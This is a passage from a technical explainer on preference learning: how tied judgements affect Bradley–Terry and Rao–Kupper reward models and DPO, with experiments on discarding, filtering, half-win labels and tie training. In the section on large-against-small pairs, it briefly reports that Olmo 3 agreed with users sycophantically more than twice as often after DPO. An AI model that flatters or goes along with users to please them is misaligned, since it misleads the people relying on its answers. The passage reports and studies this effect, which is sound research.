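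The bound depends on the Rao–Kupper assumption. If the judges instead follow Davidson's model with ν = 1, coin flips halve every gap, so the error is 1.5 at a gap of 3 and grows with the gap. If 40% of comparisons tie regardless of the gap, an answer that wins every other comparison gets only 80% of the recorded wins, so the estimated gap can't exceed log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, however large the true gap is.

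### Whether a forced choice is a coin flip

The second assumption, that labellers break ties at random, is the most doubtful. It also fits poorly with the Rao–Kupper model, in which a labeller who declares a tie has perceived a difference below the threshold. If forced to choose, that labeller could go by the sign of the difference. The better answer would then win with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and Bradley–Terry would recover the gap of 1. This requires the better answer to win 61.6% of the would-be ties. If it wins 50% of them, the estimate is 0.77, and if it wins 55%, the estimate is 0.87.

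Researchers who study perception disagree about the same question. They often show people two stimuli, ask which is brighter or longer, and tell them to guess if unsure. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) proposes that people are undecided when the perceived difference falls within a certain range. Their guesses then carry no information about the stimuli but may favour the first or second position. The paper therefore recommends adding a third response for "undecided".

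The rival model has only a cut-off on the perceived difference, with no zone of guessing. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* compared the two models on 19 sets of responses that showed a decision bias. The model without guessing did better on 18, by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. It also beat a simplified indecision model on all 19. This suggests that forced choices can carry information, although judging whether a stimulus points clockwise or anticlockwise is a very different task from comparing two essays.

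Language-model data provides some evidence too. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators picked the better answer and then rated how much better it was, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the lowest rating. If they had chosen at random in the pairs with that rating, a reward model could have predicted more than half of those choices only by luck. Meta's safety reward model agreed with 55.3% of them on the safety test set, and its helpfulness model agreed with 54.7% on the helpfulness test set. For pairs rated "significantly better", the figures were 94.3% and 80.7%.

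So the lowest-rated choices were nearly but not completely random. The label covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure", so some of these annotators did see a slight difference. The reward models may also have picked up a shared bias, such as one toward longer answers, rather than a difference in quality.

Model judges have biases of this kind. Zarei and colleagues call the reversals in their forced-choice test "not symmetric noise" because the judges tended to favour the summary next to the article. Shuffling the order can make such a bias average out to roughly a coin flip. Suppose a Rao–Kupper judge picks the first-listed answer 70% of the time when undecided. In the example with a gap of 1, the better answer wins 76.6% of comparisons when listed first and 60.0% when listed second. The average is 68.3%, which again gives an estimated gap of 0.77. Without shuffling, the estimate would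 be 1.19 if the better answer were always listed first and 0.41 if it were always listed second.

Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of length. In the same experiment, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons before the researchers equalised the lengths and about 57% afterwards. A longer summary may be more informative, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tie-breaking. But *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with people who could declare ties, and ten of the judges favoured longer answers more often than the people did.

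If judges break ties in favor of the longer answer, the learned reward rises with length and the theorem no longer describes the error, though the model may still fit the data well. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can fully represent a consistent preference, such as one for concise answers. The scores then rank a concise answer above a better but longer one whenever that preference outweighs the difference in quality that the judges noticed.

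### When the scale matters

In the three accounts, by contrast, neither treatment changes the order of two answers. A larger true gap always produces a larger estimate, and a gap of zero is still estimated as zero. For most of Llama 2's development, Meta relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to a prompt and is trained on the one with the highest reward. Halving every reward would not change which answer is selected.

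Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the ideal model's odds between two answers by e^10, or about 22,000, as in the earlier DPO example. Shrinking the gap to 0.5 reduces this factor to about 148, and stretching it to 1.47 raises the factor to about 2.4 million.

If a treatment changes all gaps by the same factor, the developer can compensate. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who tunes β by trial and error may correct the scale without noticing. "Whitening" the rewards, which shifts and rescales them to a standard average and spread, also cancels a uniform change. Meta did this for Llama 2 before applying the penalty. Neither remedy fully works for discarding ties under Rao–Kupper, because discarding stretches gaps unevenly. With ν = 3, it stretches tiny gaps by about 50%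 and a gap of 3 by about 33%.

Fixed margins and cut-offs also depend on the scale. Llama 2's training loss subtracts a margin from the reward gap, with a larger margin for pairs that annotators rated further apart. If half-wins have halved the gaps, the same margin is twice as large relative to them. A developer who treats pairs with an estimated gap below 0.2 as ties is using a cut-off on the true gap of 0.4 after half-wins under Davidson (ν = 1), or about 0.13 after discarding under Rao–Kupper (ν = 3).

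Neither the stretched gap nor the shrunken gap predicts the better answer's chance of an outright win, which is 47.5% in the Rao–Kupper example. The stretched gap of 1.47 predicts 81.3%, which is the better answer's win rate among decisive verdicts. The shrunken gap of 0.77 predicts 68.3%, which is its share of points when a tie is worth half. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* accordingly says that half-wins can work well for estimating strengths, but not for estimating probabilities.

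With three or more answers, the estimated gaps between pairs also have to add up. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, so A leads C by 2. Under Rao–Kupper with ν = 3, discarding ties produces log-odds of 1.47 for A over B, 1.47 for B over C and 2.80 for A over C. The first two sum to 2.94 rather than 2.80, so no set of scores reproduces all three. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley–Terry fits exactly only if the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons sum to zero. Otherwise the fitted scores are a compromise. If judges compare each pair equally often, the fit puts A ahead of B by 1.44 and ahead of C by 2.88. Adding more comparisons between A and C would lower both numbers, so the estimated gap between A and B depends partly on how often each of them is compared with C. With many models, and some pairs compared more often than others, such compromises can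 change the rank order.

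## Discarding tied pairs before training

Discarding ties leaves the reward gap unchanged under one account of how ties arise and widens it under another. Developers rarely know which account fits their judges. Most discard ties anyway, because DPO and Bradley–Terry reward models need a winner in every pair. Some drop only the tied pairs. Others also drop pairs with a weak preference or a small score difference, or sample many answers to each prompt and keep only the best and the worst.

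### Rules in published training recipes

Meta's 2024 rule for Llama 3 removed weaker preferences as well as ties. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the developers kept a pair for DPO only if the chosen answer was labelled "significantly better or better". The developers of Qwen2, also in 2024, sampled several answers from the model they were training and used a reward model to pick the most and least preferred as a pair.

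With 32 answers to a prompt, this method keeps only the pair made up of the best and worst answers, out of 496 possible pairs. Many of the discarded pairs aren't ties, but discarding them wastes little compute because the reward model scores each answer only once. If all the answers are about equally good, even the best and worst are nearly tied, so the developer still needs a minimum score gap.

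The developers of *Tulu 3* (2024), a family of openly documented models, had GPT-4o score the answers to each prompt. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer as the rejected one. They applied this rule to 271,000 prompts. Under it, a prompt whose answers all get the same score can't supply a pair.

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues left out pairs with an overall score of 0, which were all split votes. Under their guidelines, annotators who consider two answers tied should "slightly prefer the shorter one". If three annotators all see a tie and follow this instruction, the pair stays in the training data with a unanimous label that reflects only length. The filter can therefore keep pairs that every annotator considered tied, while it removes narrow majorities.

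*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an effort to avoid close pairs. The developers first updated an older pipeline, using stronger models to write the answers and GPT-4.1 to judge them. The new data worked no better than the old, probably because all the answers were now too good to differ much. They then made sure that every set included answers from weaker models, and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one in the pair.

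They also made pairs without a judge, using Qwen3 32B to generate every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of its size, to generate every rejected one. The table gives the average score on nine benchmarks after training a 7-billion-parameter model on each dataset.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 51.9 |
| Older pipeline | 55.5 |
| Modernised pipeline | 55.4 |
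| Modernised, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the lowest-scoring answer rejected | 57.4 |
| Large model against small model | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and large-against-small pairs combined | 60.4 |

Pairing a large model's answer with a small model's hides ties instead of removing them. Both models may answer an easy question correctly, but the dataset still lists the small model's answer as the loser. The method remains in use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on Olmo 3's preference pairs, which are built this way.

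Even when the quality gap in such pairs is wide, a model can also learn other consistent differences between the chosen and rejected answers, including ones the developer didn't intend. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model went along with users to please them more than twice as often after DPO as before. This sycophantic agreement was more frequent after training on large-against-small pairs alone than on GPT-judged pairs alone.

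Olmo 3's developers drop ties in reinforcement learning too. At that stage, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all the rewards are equal, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Removing the group saves computation without losing training signal. If a tied pair has a recorded winner, however, DPO still trains the model to favor that answer over the other.

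### Reasons to discard

If the winner of a tied pair is chosen arbitrarily, the label is noise. DPO gives that noise a lot of weight because its gradient is much larger when the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards is small. With random labels, the updates from many similar pairs roughly cancel out, but they make training less stable. If the judges broke ties by length or position, the updates add up and bias the model.

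Close pairs may also cause likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can improve while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that small differences between similar answers produce unstable training signals. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO performed worse when they added tied pairs to its training data.

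Discarding ties is also simple, because the developer keeps the standard loss and has no tie parameter to choose. If the judges could declare a tie, every remaining label means that a judge saw a difference.

Stronger preferences should also be more reliable, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests this on HelpSteer3. It hides one annotator's verdict and, where the remaining annotators all favour the same answer, checks whether the hidden verdict agrees with theirs. For medium and strong preferences, the hidden verdict always agreed.

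HelpSteer3's filter explains much of this result. It keeps three scores for each pair, and these can favour different answers only if all three mean "slightly better". The perfect agreement is therefore weak evidence about how reliable strong preferences are before filtering.

### Experiments with filtering by gap

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) directly compared close pairs with other pairs. They used a separate reward model to measure the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in three datasets: Reddit summaries (TL;DR), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. A negative gap means the reward model preferred the rejected answer. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time, and GPT-4 judged the results.

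| Training pairs | TL;DR win rate | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with the largest gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| 2,000 at random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,000 with gaps nearest zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| 2,000 with the most negative gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Near-ties were 5 to 10 points worse than a random sample on all three datasets, and pairs with strongly negative gaps were 15 to 57 points worse. A filter that removes everything below a positive cut-off drops both, so much of its benefit may come from removing pairs whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores.

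Deng and colleagues use label noise to explain why selecting pairs with large gaps helps. Errors in the labels shrink the learned rewards towards zero, much as random tie-breaking does. Selecting pairs with large measured gaps tends to pick those in which the error favoured the winner, which inflates the rewards. The two distortions partly offset each other but don't necessarily cancel.

Reward models often differ on which pairs are close. On UltraFeedback, the separate reward model's gaps correlated only weakly with the implicit reward gaps of a small DPO-trained model. Deng and colleagues therefore combined the two and marked down any pair for which either gap was small. Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 pairs selected this way, a tenth of UltraFeedback, reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, against 17.3% with the full dataset. On this benchmark, a model judge compares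 answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and length control corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

Pairs with the widest reward gap don't always work best for training. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and tried pairs from different parts of the reward distribution. Pairs with small gaps did poorly, but using an answer two standard deviations below the average reward as the rejected answer worked better than using the worst one. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate by about 3 points, to 48.2%.

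### Experiments with filtering by difficulty

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed pairs that were hard for models to learn. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of a dataset, computed the DPO loss on the other half, and averaged each pair's loss over three such runs. Training on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback-binarized raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

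A difficult pair in this sense isn't necessarily a tie, because the highest losses come from pairs where the model prefers the rejected answer. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset to test whether wrong labels were to blame. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. Flipping would have corrected wrong labels but not ties, which have no correct winner, so ties could still be part of the problem.

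Gao and colleagues think the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In their tests with Qwen-2.5 models, the best share to keep rose from 64% of the data for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also argues that a pair's value depends on the model and the training setup. If so, a filter that suits one model may discard pairs that would be useful for another.

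Pang and colleagues later tested Gao's method with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Llama-3-8B's uncorrected win rate was 30.4% with Gao's method, compared with 16.8% with ordinary DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.4%. Longer answers may account for much of the apparent gain.

### When close pairs are useful

Pang and colleagues also found that wider score gaps made better DPO data, but they kept the close pairs and used a different loss for them. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5. It then uses the other 7,387 pairs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen answer. Since 0.5 is the smallest non-zero difference in the data, these pairs should all be exact ties. They make up about 12% of the dataset, which matches the share of ties that Guo and colleagues counted.

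Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate was 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with ordinary DPO. After the same DPO stage, supervised fine-tuning on the tied pairs also gave a higher length-controlled win rate than discarding them. The improvement didn't hold on every benchmark, since Llama-3-8B did worse with MixDPO than with DPO on Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as the judge. Supervised fine-tuning on a tied pair still makes sense, because both answers may be worth imitating even if neither is better.

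The same treatment worked badly for pairs with small but real differences. Raising the cut-off to 1.5 moved about half the dataset from DPO to supervised fine-tuning, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%. A developer who discards every pair below a high cut-off may lose comparisons that DPO could have used.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes the opposite of a large-gap filter. It ranks pairs by a DPO-trained model's implicit reward gap and keeps those with the smallest gaps. This is worth trying because a pair that the model already separates by a wide margin produces little further learning. But a small implicit gap can mean either that the model hasn't yet learned a real difference or that there is none to learn. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the 2,000 pairs with implicit gaps nearest zero did worse than a random sample on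 all three datasets.

Deng and colleagues got better results with pairs that were close in another sense. They selected 6,000 pairs whose two answers scored nearly the same on a measure of how much the prompt helps to predict the answer. Training on these pairs worked better than training on a random sample in three of four tests on AlpacaEval 2, but it never beat the combined large-gap method. Two answers can score nearly the same on this measure and still differ in quality, for example if one contains a wrong date.

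### What discarding removes

Ties take as much work to collect as other verdicts. HelpSteer3's annotators, for example, wrote a short justification for every verdict. Dropping a tied pair from training loses that work.

Discarding ties also removes more data from some kinds of prompts than from others. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 comparisons with the tie rates below, which are invented for illustration. Two capable models usually give the same answer to an easy factual question, so most of those pairs tie.

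| Prompt type | Pairs collected | Tie rate | Pairs left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy factual | 4,000 | 85% | 600 | 40% | 12% |
| Coding | 3,000 | 20% | 2,400 | 30% | 47% |
| Creative writing | 3,000 | 30% | 2,100 | 30% | 41% |

The 600 remaining factual pairs are also unusual. Suppose 200 of them have an error in one answer, while the other 400 have two correct answers and the judges preferred the longer one. Length then decided two thirds of the factual training labels. If half of the 3,400 discarded ties also had one clearly longer answer, the judges saw 2,100 pairs in which both answers were correct and one was longer. They preferred the longer answer in only 19% of these and called the rest ties. Filtering removes those ties, so the longer answer wins in every such pair that remains.

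The developer could restore the original mix by using each factual pair five times, but that would also repeat the 400 length-based labels. Collecting new pairs instead would take about 20,000 factual comparisons to get 3,000 decisive ones, and the bias would remain. The discarded ties contained the evidence that extra length usually didn't matter. The two answers about Ninette de Valois provide similar evidence about adding a confidence line.

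Scores in HelpSteer3's multilingual part peak near 0, so dropping pairs scored 0 probably removes a larger share of that part than of the others. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the three English-language parts. Both models preferred a concise correct answer to a concise wrong one about 85% of the time, but when the wrong answer was longer, the rate fell to 78% for the multilingual model and 60% for the English one. Removing more multilingual pairs could therefore make a reward model trained on the whole dataset favor longer answers more, although the multilingual and English data also differ in their prompts and annotators.

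### Checks before and after filtering

A developer can catch the problem in the worked example by counting pairs and ties for each prompt type before filtering, then comparing the mix of prompt types before and after. The developer should do the same for language, topic and the models that wrote the answers. For best-and-worst sampling, the equivalent check is to count the prompts that produced no usable pair.

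For length, it is useful to report how often the longer answer wins, both with and without ties in the total. Olmo 3's developers found that chosen answers were often much longer than rejected ones. In their pairs of large-model and small-model answers, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 564 tokens, so they limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. Because this limit is also a filter, the same counts by prompt type are needed for it.

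Comparing annotators' tie rates shows whose preferences gain weight when ties are discarded. If two annotators judge 100 pairs each, and the first declares 5 ties and the second 40, discarding the ties leaves 95 labels from the first and 60 from the second. The first annotator's share of the training labels rises from 50% to 61%.

Split votes need to be counted separately from ties. Averaging them can produce a score near zero, and a filter would then discard the pair as if no annotator had seen a difference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with several annotators each. In about 39% of the pairs, annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

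To check whether a cut-off is too high, a developer can ask new annotators to pick the better answer in each pair from a random sample of the discarded pairs. If they choose the answer with the higher original score about half the time, the filter removed little information about quality. With 400 pairs and one verdict on each, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 60% agreement with the original scores would be clear evidence that the discarded labels contained information about quality.

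Finally, a comparison between filtered and full data should include a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. Otherwise, a developer could credit the filter with a gain that came from training on less data. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 2,000 random pairs outperformed those trained on the full dataset on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. Olmo 3's developers also found that performance on some benchmarks stopped improving or fell beyond 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

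## Keeping tied pairs in an ordinary loss

A developer who doesn't want to discard ties can keep them in the data and train with the usual Bradley–Terry or DPO loss. They label such pairs in one of three ways:

- A half-win credits each answer with half a win, so the target probability is one half.
- A random winner comes from a coin flip.
- A fixed winner comes from something incidental, such as a score difference of 0.01 or the order of the answers in the file.

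Giving a tied pair a random winner can teach the model something very different from giving it a fixed winner, even though the pair appears in the dataset as an ordinary winner and loser either way.

### The half-win loss

A half-win adds half of the usual loss, −log σ(d), for each possible winner:

half-win loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The first logarithm contributes ½(σ(d) − 1) to the slope and the second contributes ½σ(d), so the slope is σ(d) − ½. The slope is zero only at d = 0. Training moves d against the slope, and therefore towards zero from either side.

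| Gap d | Slope with a recorded winner | Slope with a half-win | Slope with a random winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.73 | −0.23 | −0.73 or 0.27 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 or 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.27 | 0.23 | −0.27 or 0.73 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 or 0.95 |

A tied pair counted as half a win for each response has a loss of at least 0.693, so if 30% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.21, however good the model is.

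In DPO the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every gap starts at zero and half-wins have no effect on the first update. They affect training only after the decisive pairs have changed the gaps between tied answers. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that ties in general have no effect if the model already gives both answers the same implicit reward.

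### Random winners

If a coin flip decides the winner of a tied pair, the slope is σ(d) − 1 half the time and σ(d) the other half. The average is σ(d) − ½, the same as for a half-win. But the two possible values are 1 apart, so the slope for a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.5 whatever the gap d. When two answers have equal rewards, the slope is either −0.5 or 0.5, whereas a half-win would give a slope of zero.

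The noise averages out over many similar pairs. It averages out less well when the developer flips the coin once, stores the result and trains for several epochs, because each pair then keeps the same label throughout. A large model can memorise these labels. Flipping again before each epoch avoids this.

Another option is to enter the pair twice, once with each answer as the winner. This removes the noise, but the two copies together have twice the weight of one half-win. Apart from the weight, the half-win loss gives the same result with less computation, since it requires computing the gap only once.

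### Fixed winners

A fixed winner pushes the gap in the same direction on every pass, so across the dataset the model learns the traits that fixed winners tend to share. Suppose there are 1,000 ties, each with one longer answer, and a reward model can learn only a bonus for length. With half-wins, the fitted bonus is zero. With coin flips, it is also zero on average, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the longer answer is the fixed winner in 60% of the pairs, the bonus is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 0.1, that bonus multiplies the ideal model's odds of writing the longer answer by about 58.

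DPO picks up such patterns early. Every pair's gap starts at zero, so all pairs have equal weight in the first update, which follows the average difference between recorded winners and losers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that a model therefore starts to learn an average difference in style from the first gradient step.

Breaking ties by file order does little harm if the order is random. But if the file always lists one model's answer first, that model wins every tie and training teaches its style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that irrelevant features are more likely to emerge when the answers come from a few pairs of models than when they come from a large, varied pool.

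A trivial score difference may contain some information about quality. If the higher-scoring answer is better 52% of the time, the right gap is log(0.52/0.48), or 0.08, but the ordinary loss treats the label as certain. The difference may also reflect a bias. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post, argues that features such as length are especially likely to distort a judgement between nearly equal answers. In that case, choosing the preferred answer at random is safer than relying on the judge's small score difference.

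### Label smoothing and soft labels

The half-win loss belongs to a family in which the first answer gets a share p of the win:

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The loss has slope σ(d) − p and is smallest at d = log[p/(1 − p)]. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary loss, and p = ½ gives the half-win loss.

Label smoothing uses one value of p, such as 0.9, for every pair, to allow for labelling mistakes. With p at 0.9, the gap has a finite target of 2.2. This limits the damage from giving a tie a fixed winner, but the model still learns to prefer that winner at odds of 9 to 1. Soft labels let p vary from pair to pair. If three of five annotators prefer the first answer, p could be 0.6, and a tie would get 0.5.

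Some soft-label losses, by contrast, have the same effect as discarding tied pairs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces each answer's probability with a weighted geometric average of the two answers' probabilities. In effect, this multiplies the gap by 2p − 1 before applying the ordinary DPO loss. The multiplier falls from 0.5 at p = 0.75 to zero at p = 0.5, where the loss is constant and the pair has no effect on training.

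In the paper's experiments, geometric averaging produced better answers than the mixture of two losses shown above, although the mixture fitted the distribution of preferences much better. A developer who wants tied pairs to keep gaps near zero should therefore check which formula a "soft-label" option uses.

### An experiment with ordinary DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested fixed winners in a paper released in 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025. They trained models with ordinary DPO at several values of β, using either decisive pairs alone or the same pairs plus ties that each had a nominal winner.

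Two of the tasks used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, to translate Chinese and French into English. The model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human translation. The best and worst translations formed the decisive pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed the tied pair, and the higher-scoring one became the nominal winner. Half of the training pairs were therefore ties. Slides for the conference version describe 8 translations per sentence instead of 32.

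The third task was summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B. The TL;DR dataset has several pairs of summaries per post, all with a recorded winner. To find ties, Chen and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset with DPO and, for each post, counted the pair with the smallest implicit reward gap as a tie. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the pairs. They kept the recorded winner as the nominal winner of each tie.

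The table shows some of the results. Translation scores are BLEURT scores on test sentences. Summarization scores are win rates against 256 human-written summaries, as decided by an automatic judge called PairRM.

| Task | β | Score without ties | Score with ties | KL without ties | KL with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 68.1 | 36.4 |
| Chinese–English | 0.7 | 66.7 | 66.4 | 44.1 | 13.3 |
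| French–English | 0.5 | 76.2 | 76.3 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| French–English | 1.5 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| Summarization | 0.05 | 70.3% | 63.3% | 60.3 | 35.4 |
| Summarization | 0.3 | 63.7% | 58.6% | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Summarization | 0.5 | 59.0% | 57.8% | 5.8 | 7.6 |

Including tied pairs hurt summarization most. The win rate was 1 to 7 percentage points lower with ties at all six values of β that both sets of runs used. With 256 comparisons, the standard error of each win rate is about 3 points, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single difference.

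Keeping tied pairs lowered translation scores slightly. The best Chinese–English BLEURT score fell from 67.1 to 66.6, excluding one run without ties whose translations were three times as long as the human ones. A second metric, COMET, was 0.3 to 0.7 points lower with ties at every β from 0.2 to 0.9. For French–English, the best BLEURT score fell from 76.5 to 76.4.

At equal β, the models trained with ties stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, in 19 of 22 comparisons. But a developer can also keep a model close by raising β. Training on Chinese–English without ties at β = 1.5 gave a KL divergence of 29.6 and a score of 67.1, while training with ties at β = 0.3 gave 26.2 and 66.6. Keeping the model closer to the reference is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to add ties to ordinary DPO.

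Training on ties also made the models less confident. On Chinese–English pairs outside the training data, with β = 0.1, the reward gaps between tied translations had a standard deviation of 13.2 when the models were trained without ties and 4.8 when they were trained with them. At a gap of 13, a model is nearly certain which translation is better, even though BLEURT scored the two almost equally. The average gap on decisive pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 2.4.

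### Why ties keep the model close to the reference

Chen and colleagues explain the restraint with a formula for the ideal DPO model. Let γ be the true probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = γ, which means d = log[γ/(1 − γ)]. Substituting DPO's expression for the gap gives

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [γ/(1 − γ)]^(1/β)

If people prefer A 80% of the time and β = 0.7, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's ratio by about 7. For a tie, γ is one half and the last factor is 1, so if the reference model is twice as likely to write A as B, the ideal model is too. Each tie therefore trains the model to keep the reference model's ratio for that pair. In the translation tasks, half of the training pairs were ties.

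This explanation fits half-wins better than it fits the experiment's data. Each tie had a nominal winner, so the recorded preference for that pair alone was 100%, and the loss favoured an ever larger gap. The formula applies only if the nominal winner varies enough across similar pairs for the recorded preference to average one half.

Two results suggest that the model learned little that was useful from the nominal winners in tied pairs, and that these labels mostly acted as noise. During training on Chinese–English at β = 0.7, the gaps on tied pairs stayed close to zero. For summarization, Chen and colleagues also swapped the winner and loser in every tie. At β = 0.3, the win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

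But a fixed ratio doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence, because both probabilities can fall together, as in likelihood displacement. That may be why the divergence was higher with ties in three of the comparisons.

### Half-wins remain untested

Chen and colleagues didn't train any model with half-win labels, which is the largest omission in their experiment. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether the scores fell because of noise in the nominal winners or because ties hold the gaps between answers near zero. Half-wins would remove the noise but keep the pull towards zero, which also shrinks the gaps between answers that do differ. They should largely prevent the drop if noise caused it, but not if the pull towards zero did.

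Adding ties also doubled the size of the translation datasets, and no comparison run added the same number of decisive pairs. Each task had only one proportion of ties, and all runs used the same random seed. Finally, automatic scores defined the ties, so a human translator might see a clear winner in some of the tied translation pairs. BLEURT, the metric used to select those pairs, was also used to grade the finished models.

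### Using ties to correct a bias

Balanced labels did much better in an experiment with a different aim. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) adds ties to ordinary DPO to stop a model from relying on features that only correlate with quality. Its method, tie training, gives each tie either a random winner or both labels.

Suppose longer answers usually win in the decisive pairs, so the model starts to reward length. Given two equally good answers of different lengths, it gives the longer one a higher reward, and training on balanced labels shrinks that gap towards zero. Since quality is equal, the model can close the gap only by giving less weight to length or to some other irrelevant difference. The developer doesn't need to know which features are causing the problem, as long as the answers in some tied pairs differ in them.

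The main language-model test asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the better choice. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number and the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with it. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* gives the model's accuracy when the test data kept, removed or reversed that correlation:

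| Training data | Kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details similar | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, irrelevant details very different | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The ties were added to the full set of decisive pairs, so some of the gain could come from extra data. But both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, and ties with a large contrast helped more. In a separate test on a small neural network, increasing the number of decisive pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy under reversed correlations at about 25%.

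Tie training brought no gain when the correlation held, as it usually does when test data resemble training data. A developer who evaluates only on such data could conclude that ties are useless and miss their effect on how the model behaves on other data.

*Style-Debiased DPO* points out that ties reduce a bias in the decisive pairs without eliminating it. If a reward model can learn only a length bonus, and the longer answer wins 70% of 1,000 decisive pairs, the bonus is 0.85. Adding 1,000 ties between answers of different lengths, each counted as half a win for both answers, lowers the bonus to 0.41. Adding 3,000 instead lowers it to 0.20.

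Choosing the right ties can reduce the number needed. In their later work on selection, Moya and colleagues train a model on decisive pairs, then keep the ties with the largest predicted reward gaps, in either direction. With 500 ties chosen this way, each given one random label, accuracy on a similar hotel task with reversed correlations was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. On a task where the misleading feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

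These experiments use ties that the researchers constructed, for example by replacing the irrelevant details in a hotel's profile. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes some of its ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful. Ties from human judges are less dependable because a large reward gap on such a pair may reflect either a bias the model learned or a real difference the judge missed. Selecting the ties with the largest gaps could therefore concentrate the judge's mistakes in the training data.

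## Training and testing a reward model that can recognise ties

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer keeps the gap between their scores near zero, but the Bradley–Terry model still predicts a winner for every pair. A tie-aware loss trains the reward model to predict ties too. The network still gives each answer a single score, but the formula that turns the gap between two scores into probabilities now covers a tie as well as a win for either answer.

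### The three-outcome loss

Liu and colleagues proposed the Rao–Kupper model for this purpose. The loss on each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded verdict. With the threshold α = log ν, this works out as:

loss for a win = −log σ(d − α)

loss for a tie = −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1)

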